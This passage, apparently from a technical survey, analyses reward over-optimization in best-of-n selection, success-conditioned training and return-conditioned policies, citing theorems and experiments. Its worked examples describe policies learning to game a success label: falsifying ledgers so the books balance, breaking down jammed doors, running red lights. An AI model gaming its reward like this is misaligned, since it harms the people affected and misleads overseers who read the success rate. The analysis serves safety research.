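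The typical error says little about what happens at extreme scores, where the frequency of huge errors matters most. Besides their result on KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues study a simple form of selection that keeps only the attempts whose score exceeds a threshold *t*. Best-of-*n* acts similarly when about one attempt in *n* passes the threshold. The score is the true quality *V* plus an error *X*. They prove that as *t* rises, the average quality of the selected attempts returns to that of the base policy if all of these conditions hold:

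- The error is independent of the quality, and the quality has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. For very large *x*, the sum of two independent errors exceeds *x* about twice as often as a single error does. When such a sum is huge, one huge error is nearly always responsible.
- Extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. For some *p* greater than 1, *t*^*p* · Pr(*V* > *t*)/Pr(*X* > *t*) approaches zero as *t* grows.

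They also prove that the average quality of the selected attempts grows without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent with very light tails, meaning that Pr(*X* > *t* + 1)/Pr(*X* > *t*) approaches zero.

A small calculation shows how much the tail matters. Say that half of all attempts are good, with a quality of 2, and the rest are bad, with a quality of 0. The table gives the share of good attempts among those that pass the threshold, for three kinds of error:

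| Score above | Heavy tail: Pr(*X* > *M*) = 1/*M*² | Exponential tail: Pr(*X* > *M*) = *e*^(−*M*) | Normal errors, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 61% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 51% | 88% | nearly 100% |

With the heavy tail, about one attempt in six scores above 4, and selecting those helps a lot. About one in 10,000 scores above 100, and selecting those is hardly better than picking at random, because a bad attempt needs an error above 100 to score that high and a good one needs an error above 98, which is almost as rare. Gui and colleagues prove that the same three patterns hold whenever quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of quality.

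Kwa and colleagues suggest limiting the range of the reward to prevent this failure in reinforcement learning. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order would not affect best-of-*n*, which uses only the ranking. Best-of-*n* is still partly protected, because a system that draws 1,000 attempts will almost never see an error that occurs once in a trillion, whereas a policy under a KL limit can give such an error substantial probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the highest reward that best-of-*n* can reach grows only as a power of log *n*.

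### Do real scores have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. An automated search found some high-scoring text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would take over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are evidence of light tails, although they describe the scores and not the errors in them, which nobody can observe without knowing the true quality.

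Quality fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, which is puzzling if the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors depend on quality, which violates the first condition. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows how this can happen even with normal distributions. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to score above 1, but a wrong answer is about 17 times as likely as a correct one to score above 4, so a large *n* would mostly select wrong answers. Best-of-*n* can then do worse than the plain imitator, whereas independent heavy-tailed errors only cancel its gains.

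Gui and colleagues looked for such reversals in public data on five kinds of task, including mathematics and programming. They tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt. Reversals were rare and occurred only in programming. This is reassuring for small *n*, but they also prove that a flaw confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of attempts has little effect until *n* approaches 1/δ. A reward model that misjudges only the top-scoring 0.1 percent of responses would pass a test with 32 responses and could still fail with 1,000.

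## Is training on selected successes a form of reinforcement learning?

Best-of-*n* leaves the imitator unchanged, so a system using it has to generate *n* attempts every time it needs one. Developers can avoid this with success conditioning, which trains a new policy to imitate only the successful attempts. Although the training step is ordinary behavioral cloning, one round is mathematically a conservative step of reinforcement learning. Repeated rounds make the overall change much less conservative.

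### Filtering once or filtering repeatedly

Developers can filter a fixed set of human demonstrations. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) did this with recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. It first trained a model to imitate all the games, then continued training in smaller steps on only the top-tier ones. This generalized better than training on either set alone, because the top-tier games show better play but there are fewer of them. Developers can filter a given set of games this way only once, and every action in the filtered data is still one a person took.

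Developers can also filter the policy's own attempts, and then they can repeat the process as often as they like:

1. The current policy makes many attempts.
2. A program or a person labels each one a success or a failure.
3. The developers discard the failures.
4. They train the policy to imitate the successes.
5. They start again with the new policy.

Training a language model on selected successes is usually called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. An early example is STaR (2022), in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. *Expert iteration* is a broader name for loops in which a policy imitates an improved version of itself, whether the improvement comes from filtering or from search.

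*LightReasoner* (2025) uses a very simple version of training on selected successes as a baseline. A model writes one solution to each problem in a school mathematics dataset, and the solutions with the right final answer become its training data. This leaves between 4,000 and 7,000 problems, depending on the model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model that handles images and text, filters solutions between two stages of reinforcement learning. The policy from the first stage writes four solutions per question, and the filter favors questions on which the retained solutions agree. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the result and becomes the starting point for the second stage.

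The label that marks a success can come from the model's own probabilities instead of from checking an answer. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a model explains what a customer might want before recommending a product. Each explanation is scored by how much it raises the model's log-probability of the correct product. The best of several explanations goes into the training data, unless the model predicts the product just as well without it.

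Filtering is a standard baseline in robotics. For *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), researchers let an existing robot policy make 30 attempts at each simulated task, then trained a separate copy of it on the successful attempts at each task. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) describes a larger loop in RoboCat, an earlier system. A specialist copy practices a new task, and its successful attempts are added to the training data for the next general-purpose policy.

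### What one round does to an action

Russo worked out what all these procedures aim for. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the base policy's chance of success if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual, and let *V*(*s*) be its chance of success before it chooses. By Bayes' rule, the share of action *a* among the successful attempts that pass through *s* is

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

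Suppose a robot grips a cup from above in half its attempts and succeeds in 80 percent of them. In the other half, it grips from the side and succeeds in 40 percent. Its overall success rate is 60 percent. After one round of training on its successes, it grips from above with probability 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or 66.7 percent, and its overall success rate also rises to 66.7 percent.

That is an improvement of one ninth, and Russo proves that one ninth is also the answer to two other questions. One is how far the policy moved, measured by the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The other is how much the choice of action matters, which he calls *action-influence* and defines as

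$$I(s)=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of }Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of }Q(s,a)}\right)^{2}$$

with actions drawn from the base policy. Here the standard deviation is 20 points and the mean is 60, so *I* is (1/3)², or one ninth. The three quantities are equal in every situation, if we count only the improvement from the next choice and let the base policy make all the later ones. When the new policy makes every choice, the relative improvement is at least *I*.

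If the choice of action hardly affects success, training on successes hardly changes the policy. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and the base policy picks them equally often. After one round of training, the policy picks the better option 50.5 percent of the time, and its success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 percent. Always picking the better option would give 50.5 percent, so the round achieves 1 percent of the possible gain.

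Russo's main theorem describes success conditioning as a *trust-region* method, a type of reinforcement learning that looks for the largest improvement within a limited distance of the current policy. The success-conditioned policy is an exact solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_s d(s)\,A(s,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^{+}(s)\,D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\sum_s d^{+}(s)\,I(s)$$

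Here *d*(*s*) is how often the base policy visits situation *s* in an average attempt, *d*⁺(*s*) is how often it does so in a successful one, and *A*(*s*, π) is the gain in success rate if π makes only the next choice. In most trust-region methods the developer sets the permitted distance, but here the data determine it through the action-influence.

Limiting chi-squared divergence restricts rare actions more than limiting KL divergence does, and Russo shows that the gap widens as actions get rarer. If the base policy takes an action with probability δ, a fixed chi-squared limit lets that probability rise to the order of √δ, while a fixed KL limit lets it rise to the order of 1/log(1/δ). If δ falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the highest probability allowed falls a thousandfold under a chi-squared limit of 1, but only by about half under a KL limit of 1 nat.

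Success conditioning limits the change in a single choice even more tightly. Because *Q* cannot exceed 1, no action becomes more than 1/*V*(*s*) times as likely. If the policy succeeds half the time from *s*, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen can rise to at most two in a million.

### The same step as a policy gradient

The connection to reinforcement learning is even closer during training. REINFORCE, a classic algorithm from 1992, adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Let ρ(π) be the success rate of a policy and ℓ(π) its imitation loss on the base policy's successful attempts. Russo shows that at the start of training, when the parameters θ still equal the base policy's parameters θ₀,

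$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\pi_\theta)=-\rho(\pi_0)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\pi_\theta)$$

The first step of imitating successes therefore points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE and differs only in size. Developers who collected new attempts after every step would be running REINFORCE. If they instead took many steps on the same successes, the policy would converge to π₊.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) compares several such algorithms for training language models on questions that have a right answer. If *p* is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, REINFORCE maximizes the average of *p* over questions. Filtering that uses the same number of correct answers for every question maximizes the average of log *p*. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, comes close to maximizing the average of arcsin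 √*p*.

These functions differ in how much weight they give to hard questions. REINFORCE gives an extra percentage point of accuracy the same weight on a question the model gets right 1 percent of the time as on one it gets right half the time. GRPO gives it about 5 times as much weight on the harder question, and filtering gives it 50 times as much. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings to REINFORCE's. A sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under all of them, which is to answer every question correctly every time.

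Filtering leaves out the step in many reinforcement learning algorithms that makes failures less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why this makes training stable. If the objective rewards lowering the log-probability of a bad attempt, it can increase without limit, because the logarithm has no lower bound, and the model may break down as training continues. Without the failures, the objective has a maximum, and training can converge.

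### What "cannot degrade performance" covers

According to Russo, exact success conditioning "cannot degrade performance". Performance here means the rate at which attempts earn the success label, so the theorem does not cover harms that the label leaves out. Real training also only approximates exact conditioning. In text generation, an excess loss of 0.02 per attempt could shift the success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

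Suppose a bookkeeping program is labeled successful whenever the books balance. Honest work balances them half the time, while falsifying an entry always balances them. The base policy falsifies one ledger in 1,000. One round of success conditioning raises the success rate from 50.05 to 50.1 percent and doubles the fraud rate to two in 1,000.

Russo suggests measuring progress with the chi-squared divergence because developers can calculate it without collecting new attempts. In this example it is about 0.001, which correctly indicates that performance has barely changed but would not alert anyone to the fraud.

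The amount by which fraud can grow in one round does have a limit. The density ratio of a whole attempt *x* is the product of the ratios for its *H* actions:

$$\frac{\pi_+(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)}{V(s_t)}$$

If the environment is deterministic, an action fully determines the next situation, so *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the same as *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁). Each numerator then cancels the next denominator. With *R*(*x*) equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

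$$\frac{\pi_+(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\frac{V(s_2)}{V(s_1)}\cdot\frac{V(s_3)}{V(s_2)}\cdots\frac{R(x)}{V(s_H)}=\frac{R(x)}{V(s_1)}$$

Every successful attempt becomes 1/*V*(*s*₁) times as likely, where *V*(*s*₁) is the base policy's success rate from the starting situation, and the probability of every failure falls to zero. The resulting policy is a quantilizer with *q* equal to the success rate. If the base policy succeeds 20 percent of the time, no harmful event becomes more than five times as likely, however many steps the attempt takes.

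Writing text is deterministic in this sense, because each new word is added to the words before it. But the limit applies to each prompt separately. If the model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a particular way of succeeding can become 1,000 times as likely, and filtering gives such questions the most weight.

The limit can fail when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a robot turns a door handle, and the door jams half the time. If the door opens, the robot always gets through. If it jams, the robot gives up 99 percent of the time and breaks the door down 1 percent of the time, which counts as a success. The overall success rate is 50.5 percent, so in a deterministic world, imitating the successes could make no attempt more than about twice as likely. But the robot only gets through a jammed door by breaking it, so a policy that imitates the successes breaks down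 every jammed door. Broken doors go from 0.5 percent of attempts to 50 percent, a hundredfold increase.

The problem would be hard to spot in the training data, because only about 1 percent of the successful attempts include a broken door. In nearly all the others, the door opened by chance, which the new policy can't reproduce. Language models that browse websites or talk to people also act in environments they don't fully control, so the limit does not protect them either.

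### What happens after ten rounds?

Russo left open what policy repeated success conditioning converges to. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the base policy sometimes takes. That policy can take the best of these actions in every situation, even if no demonstrator ever did, so it may outperform the best demonstrator.

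For a single decision, the probability of an action after *k* rounds is

$$\pi_k(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,R(a)^k}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,R(b)^k}$$

where *R*(*a*) is the action's success rate. Each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates. For the bookkeeper, falsifying is twice as successful as honest work, so its odds double every round. They start at 1 to 999 and after ten rounds stand at 1,024 to 999.

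| Rounds | Ledgers falsified | Books balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% |
| 15 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

Each round at most doubles the rate of fraud, but ten rounds increase it about 500-fold. In the first five rounds, fraud becomes 31 times as common while the success rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points. By the time the success rate has risen enough to attract attention, fraud is the main reason for the rise.

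The speed depends on the gap between success rates. If honest work balanced the books 99 percent of the time, it would take almost 700 rounds for fraud to become as likely as honest work. With Russo's two options, which succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, it would take about 230 rounds for the policy to choose the better one 99 percent of the time.

Brun and Sun give a general bound for a single decision. If *D* is the initial probability of the best action and *E* is its success rate divided by that of the next best, the policy comes within ε of the best success rate after at most about

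$$\frac{1}{\log E}\,\log\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon}$$

rounds. For the bookkeeper to come within one percentage point, this gives 17 rounds. For tasks with many decisions, they bound the number of rounds by a multiple of 1/ε^*p*, where *p* depends on the task and can be very large. Standard planning algorithms that know how the environment works need only on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. Brun and Sun suggest that the slowness can be a virtue, because it avoids drastic changes in behavior.

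They also count it as a strength that success conditioning never introduces an action that the base policy never takes. This gives little protection with a language model, which normally gives every possible next word a probability above zero. The base policy can therefore produce any text, and repeated rounds lead to a policy that maximizes the success label without restriction. Rarity only delays a successful action. After 30 rounds, an action that starts with a probability of one in a billion and always succeeds overtakes alternatives that succeed half the time.

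The number of attempts also matters, because developers can only keep attempts that the policy made. An action with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear in a million attempts, and the exact formula would then overstate its growth. With a small sample, the formula can also understate an action's growth. If a policy makes 30 attempts, as in the COAST comparison, an action with a probability of 0.1 percent has only a 3 percent chance of appearing. But if it appears and succeeds while half the other attempts fail, it makes up over 6 percent of the successes, and a policy that fitted those successes closely would take it about 60 times as often as before. The limits on the density ratio hold for exact conditioning with unlimited data, and a small sample can break them by chance.

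### Why robots often stop improving

Recent robot experiments have fallen well short of the optimum in the theorem. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) trained a robot to play chess. A policy cloned from 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 32 percent of the time, and one cloned from 10,000 succeeded 60 percent. The researchers then had each policy make as many attempts as there were demonstrations in its training data, and trained a new policy on those demonstrations plus the successful attempts. Neither new policy improved by more than the noise in the tests. In the smaller experiment, the original demonstrations made up about three quarters of the new training data, so a large change was unlikely.

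*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) ran a robot policy through 20 rounds of 20 attempts each, adding the successes from each round to the training data alongside the demonstrations. The policy's success rate rose at first, then leveled off despite further rounds.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) offers evidence that discarding failures is part of the reason. A two-armed robot learned to stack cups and to insert a wallet, starting from success rates of 40 and 25 percent. Training on its successes alone stalled at 55 and 30 percent. In another test, the researchers left the imitator unchanged and trained a separate, smaller network to estimate *Q* from both successes and failures. This network then guided the robot's choice of actions, and after five rounds the success rates reached 90 and 80 percent. Failures show which actions to avoid, which a policy can't learn by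 imitating only successes. However, the labeled failures in the chess experiment brought no measurable benefit, so failures don't help under every method.

Another problem is that there is nothing to imitate in situations from which the base policy never succeeds, so Brun and Sun's theorem excludes them. Even if the robot succeeds 1 percent of the time from a given situation, 20 attempts per round will usually produce no success to imitate. Davis and Recht likewise argue that, for language models, no version of these algorithms can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

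One way around this is to get successes from somewhere else. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) has a robot perform an easy task whose reverse is hard, much as pulling out a plug is easier than inserting it. It then plays the recordings backward, filters them and uses them as demonstrations of the hard task. Over six rounds, the average success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 33.1 to 96.3 percent. On four real tasks, it rose from 40 to 70 percent over four rounds. The method does more than filter successes, but the results suggest that the stalled robots lacked good examples and that repeated imitation can improve performance much more when good examples are available.

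### Which actions does the imitator still have?

If training can only build on what the base policy already does, the way developers train the base policy limits what later training can achieve. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary cloning can discard actions that later training would need. In the paper's simplest model, the clone takes each action as often as the demonstrator took it in the records. If the demonstrator takes a useful action only occasionally, a small set of records may not include it, and the clone then never takes it. The paper proves that in some environments this happens at least half the time, and that no number of further attempts by the clone is then enough to find a near-optimal policy.

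Adding random actions would bring the missing action back, but it would also cause mistakes in situations the clone already handles correctly. To preserve the clone's worst-case performance guarantee, developers could add only a little noise, so little that the number of attempts needed to find a missing action would grow almost in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

Their alternative adds variety only where the records are thin. If the demonstrator visited a situation *n* times and took action *a* on *m* of those visits, the new probability is

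$$\frac{m+1}{n+|A|}$$

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions. This is the average over every policy the demonstrator might have had, weighted by how well each fits the records. Suppose there are five actions and the demonstrator always took the same one. After 10 visits, each of the other four gets a probability of 6.7 percent. After 1,000 visits, each gets 0.1 percent. The finished imitator mixes a small share of this policy with the plain clone, and Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that its performance guarantee is of the same order as the clone's.

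For robots, whose movements vary continuously, the researchers trained a group of networks, each on a different random selection of the demonstrations. They then added noise to the recorded movements in proportion to how much the networks' predictions differed. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the policy trained on these noisy movements succeeded 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for the plain clone. Each policy then made 2,000 practice attempts per task. The researchers used these attempts to train an estimate of *Q*, which the robot used to pick the best of several proposed actions at every step. The success rates rose to 63.4 percent for the new policy and 36.3 percent for the clone.

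In a separate test on a lifting task, the gain came from having a wider range of actions to choose from, not from more varied practice. The plain clone's success rate after practice was 68 percent. The rate was 83 percent when the clone practiced and the new policy proposed the actions afterward, but only 29 percent when the new policy practiced and the clone proposed the actions. These experiments used best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, but filtering also depends on a wide range of actions, because it can keep only what the policy produces.

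This works against part of the safety case for imitation. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that asks for help and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the demonstrator allows. Posterior cloning averages over the accounts, so it gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator may never take. The bookkeeper's fraud began with the 0.1 percent probability that posterior cloning assigns to an unseen action after 1,000 visits. Mixing with the plain clone lowers that probability, but if the action always succeeds and the alternatives succeed half the time, each tenfold reduction delays the fraud by only about three rounds.

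## What happens when a policy is asked for a high return?

Return-conditioning trains on every attempt, including the failures that success conditioning discards, and lets the user choose the standard of success after training instead of fixing it beforehand.

The idea appeared in 2019 under the name *upside-down reinforcement learning*. Many reinforcement learning methods predict the reward that an action will bring, while the upside-down version predicts the action from the reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, gave the idea its best-known form. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and wrote each recorded attempt as a sequence for it to continue:

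$$\hat R_1,\,s_1,\,a_1,\,\hat R_2,\,s_2,\,a_2,\,\dots,\,\hat R_T,\,s_T,\,a_T,\qquad \hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Here *r* is the reward for one step, and the *return-to-go* R̂ₜ is the total reward from step *t* to the end. Training minimizes the same logarithmic loss as behavioral cloning, except that the policy's probability for each recorded action, π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, R̂ₜ), now depends on the return-to-go as well as the situation. The network also receives the last few dozen steps as context. For movements that vary continuously, a squared error replaces the logarithm. The finished policy then acts as follows:

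1. The user enters a target return for the whole attempt.
2. The network predicts an action from the target and the current situation.
3. The program carries out the action and subtracts the reward it earns from the target.
4. The network receives the reduced target and the new situation, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.

If the user requests 90 points in an arcade game and the first action earns 4, the network next receives a target of 86.

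In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the network on random walks through a set of connected points, where each step before the goal reduced the return by one. When they requested the highest possible return from each point, the network produced shortest paths, although none of the walks in the training data had been directed toward the goal.

### Is it better than cloning the top few percent?

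A simpler method is to clone only the few percent of attempts with the highest returns. Chen and colleagues compared this with return-conditioning on simulated robots and Atari games. A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches a trained expert on the robot tasks or a professional player on the games.

| Task | Return-conditioning | Top 10% cloned | Top 25% | Top 40% | All attempts cloned |
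|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, average of 8 datasets | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On the robot tasks, where data were plentiful, cloning the top 10 percent did as well as return-conditioning. The Atari data were scarcer, and cloning everything beat cloning any selected part in all four games. Return-conditioning avoids this loss of data because it also learns how the game works from mediocre attempts. Its lead over plain cloning was large only in Breakout, where results varied widely among the three training runs.

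In one task, a program has to pick up a key and later open a door. Random behavior opened the door 3.1 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, return-conditioning succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, and cloning only the successful attempts succeeded 95.1 percent of the time.

### Luck looks like skill

With unlimited data, a request for return *g* changes the probability of an action by Bayes' rule, just as success conditioning does, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show:

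$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

The formula makes no distinction between a return that the action earned and one that came by chance.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) illustrate the problem with a gambling game in *You Can't Count on Luck*. One action always earns 1 point. Another earns 1 point half the time and otherwise loses an average of 6. If the demonstrator chooses these actions equally often, a third of the attempts that earned 1 point came from the gamble. A policy asked for 1 point therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17. More data would not help, because the policy already copies the attempts that earned 1 point exactly.

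Asking for a high return can do even more damage. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always earns slightly less than 1 point, say 0.99, while the other earns 1 point with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise nothing. Only the second action ever earns a full point, so a policy asked for 1 point always chooses it and averages 0.01 points.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

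- At least a share α of the demonstrator's attempts earn exactly that return, from every starting situation.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that each action has its usual result except with a probability of at most ε.
- The target falls at each step by exactly the reward received.

If each of *H* steps earns between 0 and 1 point, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

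$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

With ten steps and an ε of one in 1,000, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10 if one attempt in ten earns the requested return. If only one in 1,000 does, the formula gives 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A high request therefore needs an environment with very little randomness. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero and the policy achieves exactly the requested return, provided the demonstrator sometimes achieved it.

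Paster and colleagues prove a related result for any kind of goal. A policy of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an attempt reached it gives no extra information about what the environment did along the way. Winning a gamble fails this test, because knowing that an attempt won reveals how the dice fell. Their method, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with an average that passes the test:

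1. One network sorts the attempts into groups. Training favors groups that help to predict the demonstrator's actions but do not help a second network to predict what the environment does next.
2. The program works out the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average, and the user requests a high average.

In the gambling game, the sure action and the gamble end up in separate groups, with average returns of 1 and −2.5. In tests where the best possible average return was 1, ESPER scored 1.0 on gambling, 0.99 on Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Ordinary return-conditioning scored −0.02, 0.8 and 0.57 on the same three games.

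Robot developers can use an *advantage* label instead. An action's advantage is its average return minus the average return of the demonstrator's actions in the same situation. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, conditions its policy π*0.6 on such a label. With only the two actions in the gambling game, the average return is −0.75, so the sure point has an advantage of 1.75 and the gamble has an advantage of −1.75. A policy asked for a positive advantage never gambles. This works only if the label is based on a good estimate of the average return. If it were based on a single attempt, every winning gamble would get a positive label.

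### How high should the threshold be?

Developers often label an attempt a success if its return exceeds some threshold. Russo compares this practice with a method that preserves the original goal. That method scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each attempt a success with a probability equal to its return, so an attempt with a return of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of counting. He proves that, in any situation,

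$$\frac{\text{gain with the threshold}}{\text{gain with the faithful labels}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\times\mathrm{Corr}(A,\tilde A)$$

The gain is the improvement in the true average return from changing only the next action. *I* is the action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action matters, and *A* is the advantage. The versions with a tilde use the chance of passing the threshold in place of the true return. A threshold helps if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply than the true return does, but it hurts if the actions most likely to pass it don't have the best average returns.

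Russo's example has 100 options, which the base policy picks equally often. One gives rewards close to 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are usually near 0 or near 1. Moderately high thresholds improve the average reward more than the faithful labels do, while extreme ones make it worse than before. Giving all 99 volatile options the same typical shape (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5) makes the calculation easy:

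| What counts as success | Chance of picking the steady option | Average reward | Limit on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.0% | 0.504 | 1 |
| Faithful labels | 1.8% | 0.507 | 2.0 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 | 3.3 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 | 15.8 |

The steady option passes a threshold of 0.8 about 92 percent of the time, and a volatile one about 30 percent of the time. At a threshold of 0.99, the steady option passes 1.5 percent of the time and a volatile one 6.4 percent, so selection favors the volatile options. The strictest threshold therefore gives both the worst performance and the weakest limit on how common a rare action can become.

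### Good attempts that nobody completed

Even in a deterministic environment, asking for a high return can fail because the recordings contain too few attempts that achieved one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two rooms. In the rich room, the right action earns 1 point, but the demonstrator takes it only 10 percent of the time. In the poor room, the right action earns half a point, and the demonstrator takes it half the time. Small totals come more often from the poor room, so a request for one usually sends the policy there. Only a request for a total too large for the poor room would send it to the rich one. With 20 steps, that means more than 10 points, which the demonstrator achieves at most once in 20 billion attempts.

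*Dynamic programming*, which estimates the value of individual steps, avoids this problem. It needs examples of each good step, but they can come from different attempts. Researchers call joining parts of different attempts *stitching*. Suppose some recordings show a courier driving quickly from the depot to the station and then taking a slow train, while others start at the station and show the courier taking a fast train. No recording shows the whole trip in the shortest time, so a request for that time falls outside the data, even though the recordings include both fast halves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching "the central limitation" of return-conditioned methods.

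Experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues support this analysis. They recorded a simulated dot that drifted at random toward the upper right of a plane, then trained policies to reach a goal in the center. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost every recorded walk that reached it lost more points in the ring than it gained inside, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. The policies did well when the reward rose gradually toward the goal. Dynamic programming did better than return-conditioning on most standard datasets, but return-conditioning did better on a hand-manipulation task with only 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 demonstrations of the same task, dynamic programming matched return-conditioning.

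The failure to stitch has a safety advantage. Parts of two trajectories can be harmless separately but harmful when combined, and a method that can't combine them is less likely to produce the harmful behavior.

### Asking for more than the data contain

Return-conditioning can aim above the best single attempt only by requesting a higher return than anyone achieved. Chen and colleagues report that this sometimes works, for example in Seaquest. The appendix to *Decision Transformer* shows that they requested about five times the best recorded return in Seaquest and Qbert, and about the best recorded return in Breakout and Pong. But the Seaquest policy scored only 2.5 on a scale where a professional scores 100, so even the best attempt it beat was very poor. Beating it is weak evidence that the method can exceed a skilled demonstrator.

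Many policies hardly respond to the request. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several descendants of the original method on simulated robots and found large gaps between the requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, changing the request made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues had found a close match on the same robot, so responsiveness may depend on how varied the recorded returns are.

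Yang and Zhang's remedy adds a learned estimate of *Q*, the average return that follows an action. During training, the program compares the network's actions under two requested returns. If the higher request produces an action with a lower estimated *Q*, the program adds a penalty equal to the difference. The program trains the estimate alongside the policy, using slightly raised requests, so the estimate also covers behavior that is better than the recorded behavior. Yang and Zhang report that the resulting policies track the requested return much more closely. By changing only that request, they could also make the runner match different target speeds, a task it had not trained on.

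This remedy has a drawback for safety. *Decision Transformer* conjectures that return-conditioning needs no special caution because it never optimizes a learned function, and so never exploits that function's errors. Yang and Zhang's method reintroduces a learned function, *Q*. They prove that if the data cover every possible action, their policy approaches one that always takes the action with the highest estimated *Q* as the request grows without limit. A moderate request keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior, but an extreme one makes it fully optimize a learned score, which risks the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

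### Where the limit on rare actions ends

When the requested return is within the data, the limit for success conditioning still applies. The policy is at most 1/*P*(*g* | *s*) times as likely as the demonstrator to take any action, where *P*(*g* | *s*) is the demonstrator's chance of earning the requested return from that situation. In a deterministic environment, the same limit applies to whole attempts. In the key-and-door experiment, random behavior succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, so the limit was about 32. The trained policy came close, succeeding about 31 times as often as random behavior.

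When outcomes depend partly on chance, the limit for a whole attempt may not hold, as with the robot that broke down jammed doors. A fixed target makes this more likely because it isn't lowered after bad luck. Suppose that after a traffic jam, one driver in 1,000 still arrives on time, and only by running red lights. A policy that keeps the original target will run red lights after every jam, even if half of all trips arrive on time. The relevant probability is the chance of meeting the target from the current situation, which the jam cuts from one in two to one in 1,000.

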